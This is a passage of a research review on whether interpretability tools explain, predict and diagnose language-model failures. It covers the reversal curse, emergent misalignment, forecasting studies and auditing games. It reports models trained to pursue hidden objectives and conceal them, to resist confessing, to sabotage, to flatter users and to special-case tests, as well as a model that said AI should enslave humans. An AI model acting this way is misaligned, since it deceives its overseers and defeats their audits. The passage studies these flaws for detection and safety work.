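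and $\varepsilon$ can be very small if the vectors are long enough. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, training that cuts the ordinary loss to a thousandth leaves the reversed loss at 93% of its starting value or more. The result holds even if the model has seen many other pairs in both directions, which matches the failed attempt to teach GPT-3 that such facts are reversible. Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer under simplifying assumptions, and report experiments on deeper ones that support it.

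### Testing the cause by changing the training

If the failure comes from training models only to predict later words from earlier ones, training them differently should weaken it. Several studies support this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversal tasks.

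Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, made a smaller change by adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These contain no information about whom Alice married. In their one-layer model, training on forward facts alone gives every candidate the same score when the question is reversed. With the extra statements, training moves the weights towards a solution in which the right candidate scores highest. The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which is an idealisation. The extra statements raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed questions about real facts from near zero to 50%.

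The model may have achieved that result without learning that the relation works both ways. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied models that learn by recovering hidden words and found that reversal worked only if training made the model predict the first-named entity as well as the second. Their measurements of the models' internal representations suggest that the models stored the two directions separately. The identity statements also train the model to predict "Alice", so the improvement that Ma and colleagues obtained may have a similar source, though the two studies trained their models differently.

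A perfectly symmetrical model would also be bad because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, it might learn "tall is John" from "John is tall". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore counts a reversal as valid only if the original fact implies it.

The theory makes predictions beyond the original failure. Zhu and colleagues derived from it that a model trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" will struggle to go straight from A to C unless it writes out the step in between. Researchers already knew that models had trouble combining separately learned facts, so this result mostly explained a known weakness. More practically, Berglund and colleagues proposed searching training data for facts that appear in only one order. Someone with the data could then list likely failures before testing the model.

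GPT-4's 33% result is too old to show how today's leading models perform. The 2026 experiments show that ordinary training still produces the failure in small models, but users of a large model may seldom notice it. A large model's training data probably states well-known facts in both orders, and a model that retrieves a document can reverse a fact stated in it. The failure is most likely for obscure facts that training text nearly always states in the same order. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even training on trillions of tokens doesn't remove the problem, because so many facts are rare.

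### Emergent misalignment

The reversal curse is a failure to generalise, but in 2025 researchers found a model that generalised too much. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The examples contained nothing else objectionable, but the resulting model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. The same training did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security.

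Betley and colleagues were not looking for this failure. Before publishing, they asked other alignment researchers to rate how surprising they would find each of a long list of possible results. The researchers rated the actual result highly surprising, even though fine-tuning was routine and the experiment was cheap.

The comparison with the security class suggests a behavioural rule, that the effect depends on what the bad code implies about the assistant writing it rather than on the code itself. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders to find which features fine-tuning had changed, and identified several "misaligned persona" features. One of these, a "toxic persona", was especially effective at controlling the behaviour. On this account, pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds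 of character, and narrow training on bad answers strengthens the villainous ones because that is an easy way to make such answers more likely.

Interventions supported this explanation. Steering a model towards the features increased misalignment, and steering a misaligned model away from them reduced it. Wang and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data could reverse the misalignment, even if the data was unrelated to alignment. Like insecure code, wrong answers in many other fields produced the failure, as did reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering.

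The toxic persona feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes predicted that a training procedure would cause misalignment before tests of the model's answers showed any. A developer could therefore monitor the feature during fine-tuning and stop a bad run early. But Wang and colleagues knew which feature to monitor only because they had already compared normal models with misaligned ones.

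### Looking for the cause before the failure

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for an earlier cause in the pretraining data. They first repeated the feature analysis in four open models. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned ones back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining dataset for text associated with these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Such stories are a plausible source of the features, and pretraining a model without the stories would test this directly.

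A feature that researchers find by examining a misaligned model could be a symptom of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned model exists. It reports evidence that these directions are sufficient to produce the behaviour, using random directions to control for the disruption any large push can cause. This is better evidence of a cause that existed beforehand, although the researchers knew from earlier work to look for personas.

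Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning could, on their own, predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. They describe part of the evidence as "potential signals". The method applies only once someone has decided to fine-tune on harmful data and measure the result, but it could help a developer choose which questions to test first.

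Researchers also disagree about what happens to the personas. Fine-tuning may make the assistant act more like a villain while the model can still tell its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that the model loses its ability to keep different characters distinct and consistent. The paper proposes testing between the two by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires in character as the base model would. If the assistant still turns harmful, the failure does not require the personas to break down. A developer would need to monitor different things under each account.

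### When an explanation gave foresight

Glitch tokens are the clearest case of predicting failures before testing. Their explanation mostly identifies a cause in training, with little detail about circuits. It worked because it implied something that anyone with the weights could measure before running a prompt, and because a vocabulary is finite, so a developer can check all 50,000 or 250,000 tokens. The measurement indicates only that a model is likely to mishandle a token, so no one could have used it to predict that " SolidGoldMagikarp" would come back as "distribute".

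Once Berglund and colleagues had shown the reversal curse on invented people, anyone could guess that it would affect other facts, so the behavioural rule covered most new instances without a theory. The theory added reasons to expect some remedies to work and others to fail. Identifying which facts a particular model can't reverse would require access to its training data, which the developers of the leading models don't release.

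Emergent misalignment has the most detailed account of internal features and the strongest interventions, but so far this work has helped predict only new cases of the same failure. Researchers can't check every possible fine-tuning dataset, and a persona feature is a useful warning sign only to someone who already suspects that personas are involved. Internal accounts of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, generally share this limitation because researchers derive them from attacks that already work. The circuit behind the repetition failure correctly implied that some runs of non-identical tokens would also trigger it, but again only after the original attack was public.

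Researchers were better able to predict failures when they had a measurable sign that followed from the cause and a complete set of places to look for it. A successful intervention did not by itself make prediction possible. Measuring the length of an embedding was a better guide to untested cases than steering a persona feature, although steering changes behaviour more directly. In all three cases, researchers had to come across the failure before they knew which sign to measure.

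## Whether internal explanations predict behaviour on new inputs

Researchers have also tested directly whether knowledge of a model's internals improves forecasts of behaviour the forecaster has not seen. The results range from encouraging improvement to no improvement.

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for claims about a model's internals. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, meaning that the method finds the same mechanism on repeated runs and slightly different inputs. It should also predict what will happen under untested conditions. A developer needs falsifiable claims to debug a known fault, reproducible claims to detect faulty reasoning behind a plausible answer, and predictive claims to anticipate a failure.

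They rated four families of methods and found that none met all three standards. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility because the features they find depend on the text used to train them. In one case, a feature linked to refusals in chat-formatted text did not carry over when the same model read web pages. Probes did best, passing on reproducibility and getting a "maybe" on the other two standards. Attention maps failed all three. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the rating for attention maps looks too harsh, because attention patterns have predicted behaviour in at least one careful study.

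### Predicting which rule a model has learned

In that study, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ characters of a string of length $n$. Two rules fitted the training data:

$$\text{counting: } o(n) = c(n) \qquad\qquad \text{nesting: } o(n) = c(n) \text{ and } o(j) \ge c(j) \text{ for every } j$$

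Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, like "(())", or neither, like "(()", so a model could classify them all correctly using either rule. The string "())(" separates the two. The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones after the third character. The researchers kept such strings out of training and tested each model on 1,000 of them to find out which rule it had learned. All the models were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings, but their answers to these differed widely. Sixty-six followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and 18 only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one.

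Li and colleagues tried to predict from ordinary strings alone whether a model would reject the new strings. They examined attention from the final token, where the model classifies the string, and looked for heads whose attention separated positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones from the rest. They predicted that a model with such a head had learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. The test missed about a third of the models that followed the nesting rule.

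A forecast from a model's internals is useful only if it is more accurate than one someone could make without them. Li and colleagues compared forecasts by AUROC, the chance that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Basis of the forecast | Randomly chosen new models | Models with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
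|---|---|---|
| Bracket-tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the outcomes of similar models were known, the training settings alone gave the most accurate predictions. For unfamiliar configurations, the settings were almost useless, but the internals still had some predictive value. General statistics, including how far along the string a head's attention was centred, predicted behaviour as well as the heads that the researchers could explain. Understanding the pattern therefore added little accuracy here, although it let the researchers identify where to look without fitting a classifier.

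They repeated the exercise with 79 language models of about 19 million parameters, trained to turn statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become a question that begins with "Does", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb will begin with "Doesn't". Having an attention head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted that a model would follow the correct rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

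The predictive heads often did not cause the behaviour they predicted. Li and colleagues flattened the attention in the bracket models so that every head attended equally to all earlier tokens. Models whose heads had always favoured the offending positions then followed the nesting rule less closely, while those whose heads had favoured different positions depending on how the string ended followed it more closely. In the question models, flattening the predictive heads had almost no effect. Such heads could still be used to predict a fault, but a developer who switched one off to repair the fault might make it worse.

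The same experiment casts doubt on ablations done only with familiar inputs. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had a large effect on new strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that the models had backup circuits that worked on familiar strings but became unreliable on others.

### Predicting when an answer is wrong

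In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanisms that earlier work had confirmed by intervention could reveal when a model's answer to an unusual prompt was wrong.

In one of Huang and colleagues' five tasks, a model must decide whether an item's price falls between two limits, such as $5 and $10. To solve it properly, the model must compare the price with both limits, and researchers can find the activations that carry the result. The team then made the prompts unfamiliar without changing the problem, for example by replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. This lowered the model's accuracy.

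Their stronger method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still performs the comparison. Suppose it answers "Yes" to a question in lira. The researchers copy the activations that should carry the comparison's result into runs on dollar questions for which they have checked the model's answers. If those runs now also produce "Yes", the copied activations evidently contained a proper result. If the runs ignore them, the original "Yes" probably came from somewhere else and deserves less trust. In simplified form, the score for an input $x$ with answer $y$ is

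$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} P\big(y \mid V \text{ from } x,\ \text{everything else from } b_i\big)$$

where $V$ is the set of activations that carry the result and $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are the checked questions. Averaging over many questions cancels out the peculiarities of each. The other method, value probing, trains a classifier to tell apart the values that $V$ can take, and uses the distance from the classifier's boundary as the score.

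Huang and colleagues compared their two methods with the model's own confidence in its answer and with probes on activations chosen without knowledge of the mechanism. On familiar prompts, their methods were about as good as confidence scores, or slightly better. On unfamiliar prompts, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over the earlier methods. A complete account of the mechanism was not essential, since the tasks included multiple-choice exam questions, for which researchers knew only part of it.

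This is good evidence that causal knowledge carries over to new inputs, but the method is limited as a way to predict behaviour. It needs a known mechanism and a set of checked examples, and it can judge an answer only after the model has produced it. It would help a company flag doubtful answers from a deployed model.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test on stronger models, a competition based on olympiad mathematics. Entrants get a problem that a model has solved and must judge, partly from the model's internals, whether it would also solve altered versions, such as the same geometry problem with different side lengths. On an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe reached 58% accuracy (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned reached 69%. Both are baselines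 for entrants to beat, but the simple confidence signal was again hard to match.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a two-phase test of counterfactual simulatability. A predictor $P$, which can be a person or another language model, sees an input $x$, the model's answer $y$ and an altered input $x'$. It predicts the new answer first without the explanation $e$ and then with it:

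$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

The explanation gets credit only for the improvement. Otherwise a clever predictor could make a useless explanation look good.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues used such a baseline in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) and found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped predict those decisions. The models classified structured records, where the possible reasons are few and clearly labelled. Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversation is harder to explain, and few researchers had examples of it with known causes.

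Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, built a pipeline called CHIVE to supply such data. It runs a target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags odd behaviour. It then edits the prompt in ways that might affect the behaviour, collects 30 new responses per edit, and counts how often the behaviour recurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

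In one case a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the code multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma wrote that it was between 2 and 9, and misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the pipeline renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

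Further edits narrowed down the cause. Gemma was wrong 57% of the time when the parameters were named `upper` and `lower`, and 20% when they were named `range` and `offset`. Removing the rest of the script made no real difference. The error rate was still 73% with a comment stating what the parameters did. Names that suggest limits evidently affected Gemma's answers more than the arithmetic did. The pipeline found this behavioural rule by black-box testing, at a cost of one or two dollars per investigation.

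### Three interpretability tools against a plain reading

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into yes-or-no claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped everything in between, where random variation could decide the label. Renaming the parameters moved the error rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. The false claims were plausible too, because they came from edits that the investigating model had chosen to test. After the researchers removed vague, irreproducible and confounded cases, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

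A predictor agent, normally Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and gave the probability that each claim was true. In other runs it could also query one tool up to five times: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The researchers then repeated the test with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The AUROC scores were:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
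|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved Gemini's forecasts compared with reading the conversation alone, and two made them much worse. The result held for a second target model, for a model that wrote out its reasoning, and for the full set of claims without the quality filters. Allowing more queries didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better prompts and settings for each tool. Several of the researchers had helped develop two of the three tools, so they had an incentive to make those tools work.

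The tools did influence the predictor's verdicts. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its verdict on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to a prediction of no effect. This lowered its accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%, so the changes roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour but not the link between them. Only three of 479 true claims (0.6%) had a description requested by the predictor that plainly stated that one caused the other. Searching every token in the conversations raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer hints were common but added almost nothing to what the predictor could already read.

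In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. A user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it was the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor judged that changing the default would make no difference. In fact, changing it removed the behaviour. In another case, the autoencoder helped by revealing that Gemma associated a snippet of code with a stock explanation wherever the snippet appeared.

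Direct access to its own internals did not seem to help a model either. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to judge claims about themselves, and the trained models did roughly as well as Opus 4.8, which had no access to their internals. A model that could draw on inside information should learn more from data about itself than a different model would from the same data, but Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B did not. Mayne and colleagues did find this advantage in their simpler classification tasks.

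### How much the negative result covers

The predictor could read activations but not change them. Karvonen and colleagues had to impose this limit because a predictor that could edit the prompt would run the experiment itself, and one that could edit activations would come close to doing so. But the limit excludes activation patching and steering, which provide the best evidence for most mechanistic explanations that researchers trust. The study also didn't test tools that trace circuits through the weights. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, or current tools may fail to extract it.

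The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. Anyone who can query the model can run the edited prompt and see the result, so these cases don't require an interpretability tool. The test is a proxy for the questions developers want such tools to answer, which have no clean experiment, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier, checkable cases is a bad sign for the others. That is reasonable, although the tools have helped in audits of models with deliberately planted flaws, where the flaw tends to stand out as content that doesn't belong in the conversation.

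Simulatability tests can also go wrong when the predictor is a language model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the output of text classifiers, using test samples on which each classifier was right exactly half the time. A predictor that always gave the correct label would therefore agree with the classifier on 50% of samples. On several datasets, predictors that saw only the names of the classes scored above 70%, which is possible only if they also reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

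$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

The predictors were solving the task themselves and tended to make mistakes on the same inputs as the classifier. Explanations changed their predictions only slightly. For a classifier of professions, one method described the "dentist" concept with words like "teeth" and "D.D.S.", while another listed words about professors and scholarship. Both methods scored 0.712.

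Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues wrote a dummy explanation that revealed which profession each label stood for but nothing about how the classifier worked, and it outperformed every real method.

These findings explain why an informative explanation can fail to raise a predictor's score. They apply less to CHIVE, where the tools changed the predictor's answers and a baseline of 0.81 left room for improvement. The classifiers' tasks were often easy enough to solve without help, and Poché and colleagues saw the clearest gains from explanations on the hardest task.

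### Plausible explanations of nothing

A method can also fail at an earlier stage, by producing an explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many points without correcting for the number of tests. If 5% of tests pass by chance when there is no real effect, 1,000 such tests will produce about 50 false positives.

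Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches have all produced sensible-looking results on neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one test, a probe on a randomly weighted version of BERT, an early Google language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the probe can learn which vectors go with praise. The probe's success therefore shows that the input contained the information, but not that the network had computed anything from it.

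The control is to run the whole analysis again on networks with the same design and random weights. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $m$ is the number that score at least as well as the real one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}$$

A finding has a $p$ of $1/21$, or about 0.048, if none of 20 random networks matches it. If three of them match it, $p$ is 0.19 and the finding should not count as a discovery.

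This test, run with 100 random networks, changed the interpretation of some standard results. Every layer of the trained BERT classified film reviews better than chance, but none did reliably better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. A probe that located places on the map from Pythia-160M's activations passed in the last layers, though much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings. The control rules out some claims based on probing and weakens others, but it does not show that probing itself is invalid.

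Finding the right explanation is harder when a trained network has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour. Suppose components $A$ and $B$ both copy an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher who switches off $B$ finds that $A$ alone reproduces the behaviour, and could report $A$ as the circuit. Another could report $B$ on equally good evidence, and a preference for the smallest circuit can't decide between them because each has one component. The remedy is to require that the explanation also predict the output when a researcher changes a component's value. If the input is 0 and the researcher forces $B$ to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only $A$ predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the output correctly in every such test.

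Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) raised similar doubts in *LLMs Explain't* after two of their own analyses failed. They had hoped to read relations such as "a Labradoodle is a dog" from attention maps, but the maps still looked linguistically meaningful after the researchers shuffled the token embeddings or added noise to the attention scores. By the middle layers, each position also held a mixture of many tokens, so strong attention between two positions no longer indicated a link between two words.

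The other analysis used words' embeddings to predict properties that people had listed for them, such as what an animal eats. The control shuffled these properties among the words. The paper describes the scores after shuffling as nearly the same, but on one dataset the score fell from 0.25 to 0.10, compared with 0.01 for fully random values. The structure of the dataset therefore accounted for some of the apparent success, but less than half. Replacing only each word's category with a random one lowered the score from 0.25 to 0.23, but a small drop is expected because the other properties stayed correct.

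The failure of attention maps in that study is compatible with Li and colleagues' success. A person looking at a map can nearly always find a pattern that makes sense in hindsight. Li and colleagues defined a measurable pattern and checked whether models that had it behaved differently from models that didn't, including held-out models. A pattern that appeared equally in every network would have failed that check.

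### Why some forecasts worked

The successful forecasts came from easier conditions, but these differed in several ways, and no study has varied them one at a time. One difference is size, since the bracket models had at most about 150,000 parameters and Gemma has 27 billion. Li and colleagues expect single heads to matter less in larger models. Small models also take little enough compute to train by the hundred, so the researchers could check their forecasts across many models, while a developer with one new flagship model has no comparable set.

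The type of task probably matters at least as much. Researchers can write down a correct procedure for the bracket and price-limit tasks, so they knew what to look for inside the model. Nobody can do this for an open-ended conversation, and a predictor in the CHIVE test had to work out from a handful of queries which of many details had caused the behaviour.

Huang and colleagues succeeded partly because they could use interventions to locate a mechanism and check whether it was still working. But interventions are not always necessary, since Li and colleagues made their forecasts without them. A useful next experiment would be to trace a circuit on the original prompt, give the result to a CHIVE predictor, and see whether its forecasts about edited prompts improve. This would test whether causal knowledge helps predict natural behaviour when the predictor can't run the model to get the answer.

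Even the failed forecasts were made with help that a real forecaster would lack. Li and colleagues had chosen strings that would separate the two rules, and the CHIVE predictor received both the behaviour and the edit to consider. By contrast, someone examining ChatGPT's internals before July 2023 would first have had to think to ask what happens when a user tells it to repeat a word forever.

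## Whether interpretability tools help find the cause of a flaw

A developer who has already seen a model misbehave needs to find the cause, but no longer has to think of the right question. Interpretability tools that don't improve forecasts might still help find the cause. Researchers have mostly tested whether they do on flaws they planted themselves, because nobody knows the cause of a natural failure in advance.

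### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed this kind of test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target model had a hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that rates answers during reinforcement learning.

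Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired the aim of pleasing reward models. Its training text included invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. Investigators had to find the single aim behind dozens of odd habits, so noticing one habit, such as adding chocolate to recipes, was not enough.

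*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that took part found the hidden aim. Looking at which sparse autoencoder features were active was one of several techniques used, and four teams are too few to show how much any one technique contributed.

People can't play the same game twice, because they then know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents played the game instead, since they can start afresh each time. A single agent tended to fixate on its first idea and won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on a new game.

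The interpretability tools may have done much the same job as the search tool. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the successful autoencoder may have mainly been a complicated way to search for those documents.

A fair auditing game also needs harmless models, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a flawed one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage, which makes them easier to catch than models that do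 hide it.

### Black-box tools against internal tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger game to compare tools. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it.

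Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only examples without confessions, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised confessions. The combinations gave 56 models. Before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations on about 9%. They report that KTO cut these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

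The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it won if any was right. It had to name the behaviour but did not have to explain the cause, so the game tested detection more than diagnosis.

With chat alone, the investigator won 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. The best made the target continue text without chat formatting, the second made it write the user's side of a conversation, and the third supplied the opening words of its answers. In each case, a helper model wrote many varied inputs and ran the target on all of them. When the investigator had to write its own inputs, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

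The internal tools were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target model.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools on success, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | SFT | Less than 1 point of difference |
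| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Even on the models in the first row, where internal tools raised the success rate to 46.9%, the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On the models in the last row, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Steering towards honesty had the lowest overall success rate, at 22.3%. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up these false leads.

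Internal tools helped with some behaviours. One model, trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning, was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. The autoencoder's features included ones for AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the investigator a subject to ask about. The investigator did slightly better with two of the black-box tools, finding the behaviour in 15 runs with each.

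Good evidence didn't always lead to an answer. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A stronger investigator might have made the connection, so the results for internal tools depend partly on the investigator using them.

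### Whether planted flaws are too easy to see

The main objection to auditing games is that a flaw planted with a small dataset on one topic may be easier to see inside a model than a flaw from ordinary training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 fine-tuned models, including some with planted false beliefs and some with emergent misalignment. They ran each model and its original on $N = 10{,}000$ unrelated texts, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions $j$:

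$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\Big)$$

This average usually revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the texts had nothing to do with it. This suggests that the effects of fine-tuning were not limited to its topic. When the researchers added the average difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, it wrote about high-growth stocks. An agent that had this information and could ask each model five questions identified the general topic of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

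Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning, because they think the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training example concerned the same topic, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that topic regardless of the input. To check this, they replaced the component of the activations along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning text got worse in all three models they tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two. Broad chat training left little or no trace. A tool that succeeds by detecting such traces might therefore find nothing in a model whose flaw arose naturally.

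Minder and colleagues suggest mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Mixing in an equal amount removed most of the trace, although in some models it also weakened the planted belief.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found this remedy, mixing unrelated data into the training, unreliable. They used seven training recipes to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models of about a billion parameters. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that nearly all versions showed it about equally often. Otherwise, some versions could have been easier to diagnose just because they showed the quirk more. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data clearly lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

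Other changes to the training mattered more. With an activation oracle, investigators identified the quirk in 41.1% of trials on directly trained models. The rate fell to 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk from another quirky model's answers, and to 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into the original developers' preference training. That last method is probably closest to how a real flaw would arise. The tools worked best when a clean version of the model was available for comparison, but Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models have no natural equivalent of that version.

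One reply is that researchers know the right answer only for flaws they planted, and that they can make those flaws more realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues varied their training methods for this reason, and Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool against many training recipes. This is a good argument for continuing to use auditing games, but it doesn't make success rates on easy targets more informative about natural flaws.

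The objection that planted flaws favour internal tools does not overturn the main AuditBench result, because black-box tools still did better. The black-box tools may also have had an advantage, since prompting a model to continue raw text suits one that learned its behaviour from documents.

A planted flaw can stand out. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, a model is trained to keep a secret word, and the concept of that word is active where the answer begins, though the word appears nowhere in the conversation. By contrast, the cause of a natural failure is usually a detail of the conversation itself, and nothing distinguishes it from the other details.

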